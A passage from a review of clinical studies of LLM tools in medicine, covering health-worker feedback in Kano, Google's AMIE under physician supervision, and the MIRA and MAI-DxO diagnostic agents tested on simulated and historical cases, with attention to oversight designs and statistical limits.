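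| | Lacks a diagnosis the physician made | 73.0% | −0.2 (−1.6 to 1.2) |
| Laboratory results, 354 to 575 patients per test | Orders a malaria test for a patient without malaria | 52.2% | −3.8 (−6.3 to −1.3) |
| | Orders a urine test for a patient without infection | 7.1% | +3.7 (1.3 to 6.1) |
| | Orders an anemia test for a patient without anemia | 8.2% | +5.1 (2.7 to 7.5) |

The academic reviewers were three physicians from Bayero University and Aminu Kano Teaching Hospital, each with four years of postgraduate training. Two of them rated each patient's notes, also without knowing which plan came after the feedback. They saw a clear improvement.

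Their 59 patients were not typical, because the team chose cases in which the on-site physician had rated the first plan as very harmful or had rated the two plans very differently. The fair comparison is therefore with the on-site physicians' ratings for the same 59 patients, which show no clear improvement. This selection should, if anything, have made the revised plans look better in the on-site physicians' ratings, because some patients were chosen for a very bad first rating and an extreme score tends to be followed by a milder one.

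With so few patients, some of the disagreement could be chance. The two groups' estimates differ by 12 points on whether a plan contained an error, and a rough calculation that treats their ratings as independent cannot quite rule out chance. Their disagreement about which plan would do less harm is less likely to be chance. The academics favored the revised plan by 25 points, while the on-site physicians leaned toward the original by 7.

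Across all 450 patients, on-site physicians found a few small gains. The share of plans missing a medicine fell 2.5 percentage points from 38%, and the share missing care instructions fell 2.2 points from 41%. But the number of tests the physicians considered useless rose from 8 to about 10 per 100 patients, and the share of plans missing a diagnosis stayed at 43%. The share of plans in the most harmful category fell from 2.9% to 2.0%. That drop would be important if real, but it could be due to chance.

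The survey may have hidden some small differences. If a physician rated plan A and then answered that plan B was not meaningfully different, they did not have to rate plan B, and the study recorded the two as equal. Physicians at the end of a shift may have chosen that answer to avoid a second rating. Even so, nearly two thirds of the plans had an error, and the interval for the 450 patients makes it unlikely that this share fell by more than about 4 points.

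With the AI's feedback, workers changed which laboratory tests they ordered but found few additional cases of disease. They dropped some needless malaria tests, as the prompt encouraged. They also added 27 anemia tests and 15 urine tests, and each group produced one extra positive result. The rate of treatment that did not fit the test results, such as a drug for a condition the patient did not have, stayed at about 7%. In one case, a worker received LLM feedback to make sure that a malaria test was positive before treating, but deleted the test and kept the malaria drug. The patient did have malaria, so the drug would have been right by luck.

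The physicians were also an imperfect standard. Of 49 patients with anemia, health workers ordered a test for 4 before the feedback and 5 after it, and physicians ordered one for 4. Health workers' first plans included a test for 13 of the 15 patients with malaria, compared with 9 for the physicians, though the workers also ordered more than twice as many tests as the physicians for patients without malaria.

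### Why the notes looked better than the care

As in Nairobi, the LLM had only the note to work from, so its advice tended to fix problems that were visible in the note, and someone who later reads the revised note sees them fixed. When Abaluck and colleagues reviewed the cases by hand, they found that patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure seemed to explain most of the gap between the academics and the on-site physicians. High blood pressure is very easy to see in a note. A reviewer who sees a reading of 163/107 for the woman with the leg problem, and a plan that addresses it, has good reason to rate that plan higher.

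A physician who has met the patient may see the case differently. She came about her leg, and she may have said that she cannot afford daily tablets or that she stopped taking them last year, which the record may not include. Treating high blood pressure takes years of medicine and repeated checks, and patients seldom return to the clinic. The prompt also instructed the LLM to leave high blood pressure alone unless there were signs of a severe heart condition, so its sample response went beyond its instructions. The paper suggests that on-site physicians may have doubted that treatment would work or that the patient wanted it, but it does not test this.

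Earlier research on medical records fits the explanation. *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?*, a systematic review, includes a study that checked records against audio recordings of consultations. The records captured 83% of blood pressure measurements but only 31% of the advice to stop smoking and 29% of the counseling about alcohol. *Validation of a New Method for Testing Provider Clinical Quality* reports that in developing countries, reviews of records correlate poorly with how clinicians treat standardized patients, who are people trained to present a known condition. The academics in Kano had the physician's note and the test results, so they were missing whatever nobody had written down.

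The academics could still be right. They had more training, and untreated high blood pressure causes strokes and heart disease years later, a risk that a physician treating today's complaint may underrate. In the World Bank's version of the paper, Abaluck and colleagues describe the improvement the academics saw as better management of long-term risk. The other measures cannot show whether the academics were right. The laboratory tests did not cover blood pressure, and the measure of agreement uses the same on-site physicians as its reference, so it would not reveal whether they underrate that risk.

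Hostility to AI is a less likely explanation. When on-site physicians guessed which plan was AI-assisted, they were right 58% of the time, so the blinding was imperfect. But they gave better ratings to plans they believed the AI had influenced, and adjusting for their guesses barely changed the results.

Individual judgments of harm were also noisy. The on-site physician and each academic agreed hardly more often than chance on whether a plan would cause short-term harm (kappa of 0.03 and 0.06). They agreed better on severe harm (0.35 and 0.55). The results of a study that relies on one kind of reviewer therefore depend on what that kind of reviewer thinks matters. The same caution applies to *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, the Nairobi trial, in which a panel rated AI-assisted notes higher but patients' recovery did not clearly improve.

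### Whether health workers filtered the advice

Human-in-the-loop oversight relies on the human to tell good advice from bad. The Kano study tested this by comparing each recommendation with the plan of the physician who saw the patient. A newer model, GPT-5, sorted the recommendations by whether they would move the worker's plan closer to the physician's or further from it, and labeled each one as followed or ignored.

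The LLM recommended an average of 3.75 changes per patient. Of these, 53% pointed toward the physician's plan, 35% pointed away from it, and the direction of the other 12% was unclear. Workers followed 34% of all recommendations. Of those they followed, 58% pointed toward the physician's plan, compared with about 53% if they had chosen at random.

Dividing the paper's averages gives the share of each type of advice that workers followed:

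| Subject of the recommendation | Toward physician's plan, per patient | Followed | Away from physician's plan, per patient | Followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 0.49 | 52% | 0.43 | 35% |
| Laboratory tests | 0.37 | 48% | 0.49 | 45% |
| Advice to the patient | 0.36 | 34% | 0.16 | 11% |
| History and examination | 0.73 | 24% | 0.22 | 23% |
| All recommendations | 1.98 | 37% | 1.32 | 34% |

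Workers were noticeably better at judging recommendations about prescriptions and advice to patients than the total in the bottom row suggests. Overall, they followed helpful and unhelpful recommendations at similar rates, partly because more than a third of the helpful ones were about history and examination, such as asking another question or repeating a measurement, and workers seldom followed those. Without that category, they followed 45% of helpful recommendations and 36% of unhelpful ones. On laboratory tests, they could barely tell helpful recommendations from unhelpful ones, which fits the many extra tests that came back negative.

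Workers ignored two thirds of what the LLM suggested, so this was not the simple deference that experiments on automation bias look for. They were skeptical, but not skeptical of the right things. Their selectiveness also had a cost. Per patient, they adopted 0.74 changes toward the physician's plan and 0.44 away from it, a net gain of 0.30. Accepting everything would have given a net gain of 0.66, along with three times as many changes in the wrong direction. (This arithmetic counts a wrong antibiotic and a forgotten piece of advice as equal, which no clinician would.)

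The filtering may have been weak partly because the worker and the LLM had nearly the same information. The researchers tested part of this idea by giving the LLM the physician's account of the patient's symptoms and examination, together with the health worker's diagnosis and plan. Its advice on laboratory tests improved, with helpful recommendations rising from 0.37 to 0.47 per patient and unhelpful ones falling from 0.49 to 0.42. Results for prescriptions and other advice changed little. Even with the physician's findings, the LLM made more than one recommendation per patient that pointed away from the physician's plan. A lack of detail in the health workers' notes therefore explains only a small part of the problem, unless the physicians' notes also lacked detail.

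"Helpful" here means closer to what one physician did. If the LLM advised treating high blood pressure and the physician had not treated it, the advice counted as unhelpful, although the academic reviewers might have approved of it. The study can show that workers did not steer toward the physician's plan, but not how much of the advice they accepted was medically wrong.

### What the study cannot show

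The health workers knew that nobody would act on their plans. They had no patient pressing them for an antibiotic and no clinic revenue to consider. They also had less reason to work through a difficult recommendation than if they had been treating the patient. Real responsibility might make them filter advice better or stick to their first plan.

Many of the cases were beyond the workers' usual scope. Outside the study, the worker would have referred the patient to a physician in 77% of visits, and physicians considered 24% of the patients in the properly randomized sample seriously ill. An LLM might help more with the routine illnesses that these workers normally manage, or it might have less to add. The physicians had test results that the workers lacked when writing their plans, which inflates the error rates in both versions but should not bias the comparison between them.

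The study tested one model with one prompt in two clinics, which is a narrow base for general conclusions. A prompt that was less strict about malaria testing or gave more weight to high blood pressure could have changed several of the results, and a stronger model might have given better advice. The study took place in the dry season, when malaria is uncommon. Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues (2025), in conference slides with the same title as the registry entry, add that EHA's health workers are better trained than average, so less skilled workers might benefit more from the feedback or have more trouble judging it.

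The World Bank version nevertheless concludes that LLM support for frontline health workers is "not yet a public health priority" in low- and middle-income countries. The results are a fair argument against rolling out this tool just because its notes got good reviews. They are weaker evidence about how much priority such tools deserve across dozens of countries, particularly since the two groups of physicians disagreed about whether treating high blood pressure was a benefit.

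## A diagnostic agent that interviews patients under physician supervision

In Nairobi and Kano, the LLM could comment only on what a health worker had typed. Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) questions patients directly. It also tells them what might be wrong, so a mistake can reach them before any clinician has reviewed it.

Until 2025, AMIE had interviewed only actors. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* describes one such study, in which specialists judged AMIE's management reasoning to be no worse than that of 21 primary care physicians across 100 scripted cases. Google's researchers have since tested two ways of supervising AMIE's interviews. In Boston, a physician watched each chat with a real patient as it happened. In a study with actors, AMIE withheld its conclusions until a physician had reviewed them. (A separate trial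 tested AMIE as an adviser to cardiologists, not as an interviewer.)

### How AMIE conducts an interview

Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, describe the version that the Boston patients used. It ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose LLM, with no extra medical training. Instead, the team wrote detailed instructions and refined them with clinicians' feedback and practice chats with simulated patients. The instructions divide an interview into five phases:

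1. Intake: AMIE asks for basic details and the main complaint.
2. History taking: AMIE asks about symptoms and medical history, choosing questions based on the conditions it is considering and the facts it lacks.
3. Diagnostic validation: AMIE asks questions that help to separate the leading possibilities, then summarizes what the patient has told it and invites corrections.
4. Assessment: AMIE presents possible diagnoses and next steps as topics for the patient to raise with a clinician.
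5. Wrap-up: AMIE answers questions, sometimes revising its assessment, until the patient ends the chat.

Throughout the interview, AMIE updates a working record that the patient does not see. It contains a summary of the patient, a differential diagnosis, a list of information gaps and a draft management plan. For the 67-year-old man with a cough, a fever and shortness of breath, the differential might start with pneumonia, and the gaps might include whether one of his legs is swollen. AMIE would then ask about his legs. If one is swollen, AMIE moves a blood clot in the lung up the differential and adds new gaps, such as whether he has recently had surgery.

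### Live supervision in a Boston clinic

The study ran from April to November 2025 at a primary care practice with about 40,000 patients, part of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. Patients who had booked an urgent visit chatted with AMIE from home up to five days beforehand. A physician followed each chat on a video call by watching the patient's shared screen, with their own camera and microphone off. Seven internists shared this job. They had instructions to interrupt if any of these four things happened:

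- There was immediate concern that the patient would harm themselves or someone else.
- The chat caused the patient significant emotional distress.
- The supervisor saw potential for clinical harm in the conversation.
- The patient asked to stop.

AMIE's messages went straight to the patient while the supervisor watched and could intervene, an arrangement known as human-on-the-loop oversight. After the chat, the supervisor stayed on the call to address the patient's concerns and correct any errors. The patient's visit was always with a different clinician, who was supposed to receive the transcript and a summary beforehand. These included AMIE's list of possible diagnoses but not its management plan, which the researchers withheld for a later comparison.

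One hundred patients completed a chat with AMIE, and no supervisor stopped a chat. On three occasions, a supervisor addressed the patient during or after the chat. One clarified the patient's symptoms and ruled out a possible emergency. Another clarified when the patient should seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE, which had described a past operation as upcoming.

These three remarks come from the preprint. The version in *The Lancet*, which Libnanews' *AMIE* dates to October 8, 2026, has a higher count. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* reports one hallucination (a false statement by the AI) and clinical clarifications in five cases. Digital Trends' *A clinical study with Google's special chatbot shows a strong future* describes the five as additions of missing clinical information. None of the news reports explains the difference, but the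 preprint may have used a narrower definition.

By either count, supervisors contributed to the interviews even though they never stopped one. Two of the three remarks in the preprint concerned emergencies. Without a supervisor, those patients might have waited up to five days for a clinician to raise the same points.

### What zero stops in 100 chats can prove

A study of 100 chats could easily see no stops even if stops were fairly common. Suppose every chat has the same probability p of needing one. The probability that 100 chats pass without a stop is (1 − p)^100. If p is 1%, this works out at 37%. If p is 3%, it is just under 5%, the usual threshold for calling a result unlikely. The exact limit is:

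p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) = 0.0295

The result is therefore compatible with any true rate from zero to about 3%, or roughly one chat in 34. A shortcut known as the rule of three gives nearly the same answer: after n chats without an event, the upper limit is about 3/n. (A two-sided 95% interval would extend to 3.6%.)

The clinic had 1,452 urgent visits during the study. If AMIE had interviewed all the patients and 3% of the chats had needed a stop, supervisors would have stepped in about 44 times. The most serious events in primary care are rarer than that, so a small study is even less likely to include any. In the Nairobi trial, fewer than 4 patients in 1,000 went to hospital or died. At a rate of 4 in 1,000, a study of 100 chats has a 67% chance of including no such events. To show that fewer than 1 chat in 1,000 needs a stop, researchers would need about 3,000 chats without one.

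The 3% limit also applies to how often supervisors would stop a chat, not how often a chat is dangerous. If supervisors would recognize only half of the dangerous chats, the limit for dangerous chats doubles to about 6%. The 3% limit holds only for patients like those in the study. Triage staff had already excluded anyone who needed emergency care, and no participant went on to need it, so the study cannot show whether AMIE would send such a patient to hospital. It also cannot show how AMIE would perform without a supervisor, and researchers have so far tested unsupervised agents mostly on simulated patients and past records.

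### Diagnoses and plans

Eight weeks after each visit, three internists who had not seen AMIE's output reviewed the patient's record and settled on a final diagnosis. Two of them then looked for it in AMIE's list. AMIE had listed the final diagnosis for 88 (90%) of the 98 patients who kept their appointments, always within its first seven suggestions. It was in the top three for 73 patients (75%) and first for 55 (56%). In 8 of the 88 cases, the match was very close rather than exact.

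A clinician who wants a reminder of conditions to consider can use a list that contains the right diagnosis 90% of the time. But a patient reading it alone at home may focus on the first entry, which did not match the final diagnosis in 44% of cases.

For 52 of the 98 patients, the final diagnosis rested on a clinician's judgment, with no test to confirm it. That clinician may have read AMIE's list before the visit and been influenced by it, which would make AMIE look more accurate. AMIE's accuracy was somewhat higher in this group, although easier cases or chance could also explain that. Its accuracy was also high for the 46 patients whose diagnosis a test had confirmed, so the clinicians' exposure to the list cannot account for most of the result.

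The Boston data suggest that a clinic could not rely on AMIE's uncertainty to decide which cases supervisors can skip to save time. AMIE's stated confidence rose during the chats whether or not its first-ranked diagnosis was correct, and its uncertainty did not differ significantly between correct and incorrect cases.

A panel of eight physicians also rated AMIE's diagnoses and management plans against those of the clinicians who saw the patients. Most of these clinicians were physicians, but nurse practitioners were due to see 12 of the 100 patients. Three panel members rated each case on a five-point scale, and the table shows counts of their median ratings.

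| Quality rated | AMIE: top rating, of 98 cases | Clinicians: top rating, of 98 cases | AMIE: unfavorable | Clinicians: unfavorable | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differential diagnosis | 59 | 66 | 4 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Appropriateness of plan | 64 | 74 | 4 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Safety of plan | 86 | 87 | 2 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Practicality of plan | 73 | 91 | 2 | 0 | 0.003 |
| Cost-effectiveness of plan | 66 | 86 | 4 | 0 | 0.004 |

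The clinicians' plans were clearly better on practicality and cost. When the panel compared plans side by side for overall quality, it preferred the clinician's plan in 26 cases and AMIE's in 25, and rated the other 47 equal.

The clinicians had more information than AMIE, which had only the chat. They could examine patients and read their records, and many also had AMIE's transcript. *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam, 2026) adds that clinicians may have benefited from knowing their own clinic. Brodeur and colleagues think AMIE's limited information led it to consider a wider range of diagnoses, which made its proposed investigations less practical and more expensive.

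The blinding was weaker than the preprint suggests. To hide the source, an LLM rewrote all the plans in one format, and the researchers cut the longer list of diagnoses, usually AMIE's, to match the shorter one. The panel correctly identified the source in 59% of cases, but that figure counts the 16% of cases in which its members didn't guess as failures. When they did guess, they were right about 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

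### Who took part, and what was missing

Participants had to be existing patients of the practice, have English as their primary language and use the practice's online portal. They also needed a laptop or desktop computer, because the screen-sharing setup ruled out phones. The study excluded patients with a known pregnancy or a mental health complaint. People over 60 made more than half of the clinic's urgent visits, whereas about half of the participants were under 50.

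The count excludes 14 of the 114 people who started a chat. Seven had technical problems or departed from the protocol, and system failures affected another five. The other two had concerns that the study excluded, one related to pregnancy and one to mental health. In both cases, the reason for the visit in the patient's chart did not match what the patient wanted to discuss. A clinic that relies on booking information to keep certain patients away from an agent should expect some to reach it.

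The study had no comparison group. Patients' attitudes toward AI improved after the chat, and many clinicians felt better prepared, but nobody knows how similar patients would have fared without AMIE. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam, who both work for Google, acknowledge that the study cannot quantify AMIE's benefit over usual care. For the same reason, it probably falls short of tier E2 in Xu and colleagues' evidence map. Patients also knew that a physician was watching, which may have discouraged them from challenging AMIE with things they had read online.

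After 50 chats, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because responses were slow. They expected little loss of quality, but the main results combine the two versions. With no stops in about 50 chats, either model alone could still have a true stop rate of up to about 6%.

The clinician was supposed to provide a second check by reading the transcript before seeing the patient. AMIE had no connection to the clinic's record system, so staff had to store each transcript securely and then email it. Clinicians returned surveys for 60 of the 98 visits, and in 16 of those (27%) they said they had no chance to read the transcript or summary. The second check is therefore known to have been possible in only 44 of the 98 visits. Clinicians found the material helpful in 33 of these 44 and thought it might have changed what they did in 25.

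One clinician rated the chat as somewhat harmful. The patient had seemed more anxious after AMIE listed lymphoma, a type of blood cancer, as a possible diagnosis. The supervisor had not stopped the chat. Anxiety like this may be too mild to count as significant distress, or may develop only after the patient has logged off.

### Letting a physician review the case afterwards

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested an arrangement in which a physician could have removed the lymphoma suggestion before the patient saw it. Its version, guardrailed AMIE, may not give individual medical advice, which the paper defines as a diagnosis or a recommendation tailored to the patient. One agent interviews the patient. A second checks each reply before it is sent and, if it contains such advice, rewrites it up to three times. After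 the interview, a third agent writes a clinical note with a diagnosis and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient.

A physician later opens the case in a "clinician cockpit", which displays the transcript, the note and the draft message. The physician can edit the note and the message, then approve the message or request a follow-up consultation. A physician therefore oversees the advice, though no clinician watches the interview itself.

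The researchers tested the system in a virtual version of a medical school examination in which actors play patients. The actors went through each of 60 scenarios three times by text chat, once with guardrailed AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Both human groups, of 20 clinicians each, had to follow the same rule against giving advice and write the same documents as AMIE. Another 20 physicians, with a median of 12 years' experience, reviewed the cases without knowing who had done the interview. Independent physicians then rated the results.

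| Measure | Guardrailed AMIE | Physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual medical advice | 90% | 72% | 92% |
| Warning signs in the scenario that the interview covered | 64% | 40% | 52% |
| First-ranked diagnosis correct, as judged by an LLM | 82% | 53% | 63% |
| Patient message approved, with or without edits | 93% | 80% | 93% |
| Favorable rating of overall quality after review | 68% | 35% | 43% |

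AMIE matched or beat the human groups on nearly every measure, but the study's format suited it. The clinicians were not used to withholding their conclusions from patients, and the researchers gave them no specific training in text interviews or in the rule against giving advice. Vedadi and colleagues, all of whom work for Google, warn that the results do not show how these professions perform in ordinary practice.

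The results are least encouraging for the review step. The independent raters judged that the reviewing physicians' edits improved AMIE's differential diagnosis in only 4 of the 60 scenarios and made it worse in 13. Edits to the human groups' work helped more often, in 12 scenarios for the physicians and 10 for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. AMIE's drafts were better to begin with, so edits had less room to improve them and were more likely to make them worse. But the raters also judged that the reviewer had not edited the message to the patient appropriately in 43% of AMIE's cases.

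Reviewers were more useful in consistently correcting details that AMIE had invented or misremembered, which they could check against the transcript, and in improving the arrangements for follow-up. The raters' verdict on the diagnoses is also open to question, because reviewers sometimes edited notes for brevity or billing, and the raters may have had other priorities. In Kano, too, two groups of physicians judged the same plans from different positions and reached different conclusions.

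The paper claims that review saves around 40% of physicians' time, because reviewing one of AMIE's cases took about 60% as long as physicians had needed for a full text consultation in an earlier AMIE study. The two times come from separate studies, and few physicians normally consult by typing, so the saving over an ordinary visit could be quite different. Reviewers also found the work demanding, partly because AMIE wrote longer notes than the clinicians did.

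### What each kind of supervision costs and catches

Live supervision occupies a physician for the setup, the whole chat and the debrief. In Boston, supervisors also had to help some patients log in and share their screens. All the patients still had an appointment afterwards, so the arrangement almost certainly used more physician time than it saved, although the study did not measure this. Supervisors made one remark for every 33 chats they watched, according to the preprint, or one for every 16 to 20, according to the figures from *The Lancet*. Using that much physician time may be reasonable in a first trial with real patients, but few clinics could spare it routinely.

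Later review is less of a burden on the physician, who reads a finished case instead of following a conversation and does not have to be available when the patient is. But the 40% saving depends on review replacing a consultation. If every patient also sees a clinician, as in Boston, later review also adds to the workload.

The two arrangements also catch different problems:

| Problem | Physician watching live | Physician reviewing later |
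|---|---|---|
| Patient describes an emergency | Can step in at once | Finds out only on opening the case |
| Agent fails to ask an important question | Can ask it during the debrief | Can notice the gap, but needs a follow-up consultation to fill it |
| Agent suggests a wrong or alarming diagnosis | Can correct it after the patient has read it | Can remove it before the patient reads it |
| Agent's plan contains an error | Did not see the plan in Boston | Can correct it before approving the message |

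A physician who reviews an interview afterward is limited by the questions the agent didn't ask. Guardrailed AMIE covered 64% of the warning signs in the scenarios, more than either human group, though no clinician would be expected to ask about all of them. The reviewing physicians said they wanted more ways to contact patients and escalate care. In one case that Vedadi and colleagues reproduce, AMIE's note did not mention that the patient might need hospital care. A reviewer has to notice such an omission unaided, and any delay before the review also delays hospital care.

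Some services use an arrangement between the two. Mo, a chat agent from the French health company Alan, replies to patients directly, but a general practitioner must rate each reply within 15 minutes and can take over the conversation. This shortens how long an error can go uncorrected, but a physician must still be on duty whenever patients are chatting.

### The next trials

Neither of these studies randomly assigned real patients to care with or without AMIE, but a larger trial may do something close to that. On February 3, 2026, *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* (Schaekermann and Chen, 2026) announced a partnership between Google and Included Health, a US virtual care provider. The trial is to recruit consenting patients across the country and compare Google's conversational AI with standard practice. It still needed ethics board approval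 at the time. In late July, the American Hospital Association's *Google, Health Systems Collaborate on Evidence-Based AI* (2026) cited only the February announcement, and no results appear to be public. The announcement does not give the number of patients, the main outcome or how clinicians will supervise the AI. The form of supervision will determine whether the results apply to live supervision, later review or neither.

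Google DeepMind announced a related project on April 30, 2026. In *AI co-clinician*, Karthikesalingam, Natarajan and Kohli (2026) propose "triadic care", in which AI agents help patients under their physician's authority. Google DeepMind plans to evaluate the system in stages in the United States, India and Australia, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *Google DeepMind Launches AI Co-clinician Initiative With Phased Three-Country Clinical Evaluation*.

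The early results come from tests without real patients. In one, the system answered 98 realistic primary care questions and made no critical errors in 97. By the same reasoning as for the Boston chats, one failure in 98 is compatible with a true critical-error rate of up to nearly 5%. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AI co-clinician beats GPT-5.4 in blind doctor tests* reports that experienced doctors still outperformed the system in simulated consultations, particularly at identifying critical warning signs and conducting physical examinations. A physician who reviews a case only afterwards relies on the agent having asked about those warning signs.

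## Agents tested on simulated patients and past records

Studies with actors are safe for patients but hard to scale because every consultation takes people's time. Some developers therefore simulate the patient with software and take the test results from old hospital records. An agent can work through hundreds of these cases without affecting anyone's care, and researchers can compare its diagnoses with those the hospital recorded. Some of the widest performance gaps between AI and physicians come from such tests.

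### A patient and a hospital made of software

*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of MIRA, an agent designed to manage an emergency visit from the first question to admission. The cases come from MIMIC-IV, a research database of patients seen between 2008 and 2019 at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, the Boston hospital where AMIE interviewed real patients.

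Two LLMs hold the consultation. One plays the patient, using only the history the original doctors wrote down. If a question goes beyond that history, it says it doesn't know. The other is MIRA, which runs on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. MIRA has 11 tools that copy what a doctor can do in a hospital's record system, such as ordering a blood test, prescribing a drug or booking an operation. When MIRA orders a test, a simulated record system returns the patient's real result from the first 24 hours in hospital.

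When MIRA orders a test that the hospital never ran, it receives "N/A". *Evolving Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment* (2025) instead uses a model trained on health records to generate the missing result. A generated result may be wrong, and the MIRA team argues that even small inaccuracies could carry through an agent's later decisions. But "N/A" also gives the agent a clue, because it suggests that the original doctors saw no need for the test, just as an available result suggests that they did.

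### From complaint to antibiotics

Kather's supplement to *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* illustrates the process with a pneumonia case. MIRA starts with only the main complaint and questions the simulated patient about symptoms. It can also request the examination findings from the record and call a planning tool, which uses a separate reasoning model to draft the next steps.

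MIRA then orders a long list of blood tests. The white cell count is 13.6, above the normal limit of 10, which suggests an infection. Creatinine, a measure of kidney function, is slightly high, which matters because the kidneys clear many drugs. The result for D-dimer, a test that helps rule out blood clots, is "N/A", so MIRA continues without it.

Next, MIRA requests a chest CT scan because of the patient's cough, breathlessness, fever and reduced breath sounds. It receives a written report, not the images. The report describes dense consolidation in the left upper lobe, meaning that something other than air fills part of the lung. MIRA diagnoses pneumonia, admits the patient, and prescribes their usual medicines and two antibiotics, with doses and instructions. No human approves any of these orders.

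### MIRA's scores and errors

MIRA reached the recorded diagnosis in 88.9% of 574 cases. All the patients had one of eight conditions, and about a quarter had appendicitis. MIRA missed appendicitis in 2 of 148 cases. It did worst on pneumonia (72.4%) and urinary tract infections (77.6%).

Ten physicians in Germany worked through 311 of the cases with the same simulated patient and the same tools. One group had four board-certified physicians, who had completed specialist training. The other had four residents, who were still training, and two specialists. Each group covered all 311 cases, with one physician per case.

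| Measure | MIRA | Board-certified group | Mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 87.8% | 78.1% | 71.1% |
| Share of the hospital's blood tests ordered | 51.1% | 28.3% | 34.6% |
| Share of the hospital's scans ordered | 55.3% | 61.5% | 62.5% |

The physicians' scores probably understate what doctors can do at the bedside. Board-certified physicians using the simulation missed 22% of the cases, all of which doctors had diagnosed correctly in a real emergency department. The benchmark excluded patients whose emergency department diagnosis didn't correspond to the final one, so the original doctors' perfect record doesn't measure their skill.

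The simulation's format may explain some of those misses. Hospital doctors often order blood tests in ready-made panels, but the simulation made everyone choose from 246 individual tests. Selecting 30 tests is tedious for a person but effortless for software, and a physician who skips a key test may miss the diagnosis. Each board-certified physician also handled about 78 cases, so one weak participant could have lowered the group's score by several points.

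One physician reviewed the safety of 468 MIRA prescriptions for 56 patients and found no severe drug interactions, allergy conflicts or doses unsuited to the patient's kidneys. Three cases of duplicated treatment were clinically reasonable, but their instructions could have been clearer. The physician also found 15 prescriptions with the wrong route, such as by mouth instead of into a vein, 11 with the wrong dose and 8 with the wrong unit. Some of these errors could harm a patient, though none counted as a severe danger in the safety review. With no severe dangers found in 56 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 5%, by the same calculation as for AMIE's 100 chats.

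In a separate test, Ferber and colleagues constructed 80 cases of pneumonia and blood clots in the lung to check whether MIRA would admit the right patients. It admitted all 38 who needed to be in hospital and 9 of the 42 who could have gone home.

### What the reviewers objected to

*Nature* published the reviewers' reports and the team's replies in a *Peer Review File*, which shows how much the comparison depended on choices about scoring and staffing.

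The first submission reported that MIRA matched 94.6% of patients' existing medicines, compared with 5.1% for physicians. The gap arose largely because the scoring rule gave no credit to some physicians who wrote "continue home meds", as doctors often do in an emergency department. After the team changed the rule, a newly recruited group of board-certified physicians differed from the hospital's record in only 11.5% of decisions. The team now describes this task as a test of documentation, not clinical skill.

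The original comparison used only the mixed group, and reviewers objected that four residents and two specialists could not represent experienced emergency physicians. The team replied that Germany has no board certification in emergency medicine and that residents provide most of the frontline care there, but it added the new group of four board-certified physicians anyway. MIRA led the mixed group by about 17 percentage points and the new group by about 10.

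Another reviewer worried that the simulated patient was a "perfect historian", because its answers came from a tidy summary that doctors had written after the event. The team checked all 933 conversations and found none in which the patient gave away the diagnosis too early. It also rephrased doctors' questions and found that the patient's answers stayed consistent 99.4% of the time. These are good checks that the simulation works as designed, but the simulated patient still differs from real patients, who forget things, contradict themselves and answer a question differently when a second person asks it. The reviewer accepted the additional work but noted that only a prospective trial could fully remove the limitation.

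Reviewers also suspected that MIRA was more accurate because it ordered extra blood tests. The team replied that MIRA typically ordered seven more of the recorded tests per patient than the board-certified physicians, but only about half as many as the hospital had ordered, and that it did not order more scans. This makes runaway costs less likely, but it doesn't show how accurate MIRA and the physicians would have been with each other's test results.

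Another objection was that LLMs from the same family as MIRA had scored many of its answers. In response, a physician rechecked 200 of the diagnostic verdicts and agreed with 96.5% of them. A further objection was that GPT-4o's training data might have included MIMIC-IV. The team considers this unlikely because access to the database requires registration, but acknowledges in the published paper that its results may be an upper bound.

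When the researchers changed the simulated patient's sex, MIRA's accuracy fell by 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 17.5). They still described its performance as stable across different kinds of patients, because the drop was no longer statistically significant after correction for testing six scenarios. With only 80 cases per scenario, the lack of a significant result is weak evidence of stability.

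### Microsoft's diagnostic panel

Microsoft's MAI-DxO is designed only to diagnose. It coordinates several AI agents that act as a panel of physicians, proposing explanations and challenging one another's conclusions. The system starts with a short description of the patient, then requests more details or tests. Another AI agent answers these requests from the case file. According to Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis*, this agent may generate an answer when the file has none.

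A study of Microsoft's AI diagnosis tool, MAI-DxO, appeared in *Science* on October 22, 2026. *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO running on GPT-5 solved 83.2% of 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians. The journal publishes such cases because they are difficult and instructive. Of 325 more typical cases, from patients admitted to hospital by an emergency department, MAI-DxO solved 80.3% and the physicians solved 46.8%.

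In an earlier version of the comparison, MAI-DxO scored 85.5% and 21 physicians scored 20%. *AI vs doctors* (Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy, 2025) criticized that version for denying the physicians textbooks and colleagues. In the *Science* study, physicians scored 36% with reference materials and about 22% without them. Access to books and online resources therefore raised scores by about 14 percentage points, but it addresses only part of the criticism, because a generalist with a case this obscure would normally consult a specialist or refer the patient.

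The emergency cases have a different weakness, because some of their reference diagnoses may be wrong. Libnanews reports that clinicians reviewed 71 cases in the database and corrected the reference diagnosis in 13 (18%). If the unreviewed cases had errors at the same rate, a perfect diagnostician would score about 82% against the uncorrected diagnoses. A score of 80.3% would then be close to the maximum, or would include some matches with wrong diagnoses. However, the 71 cases may not be typical, and errors in the reference diagnoses would lower the physicians' scores too.

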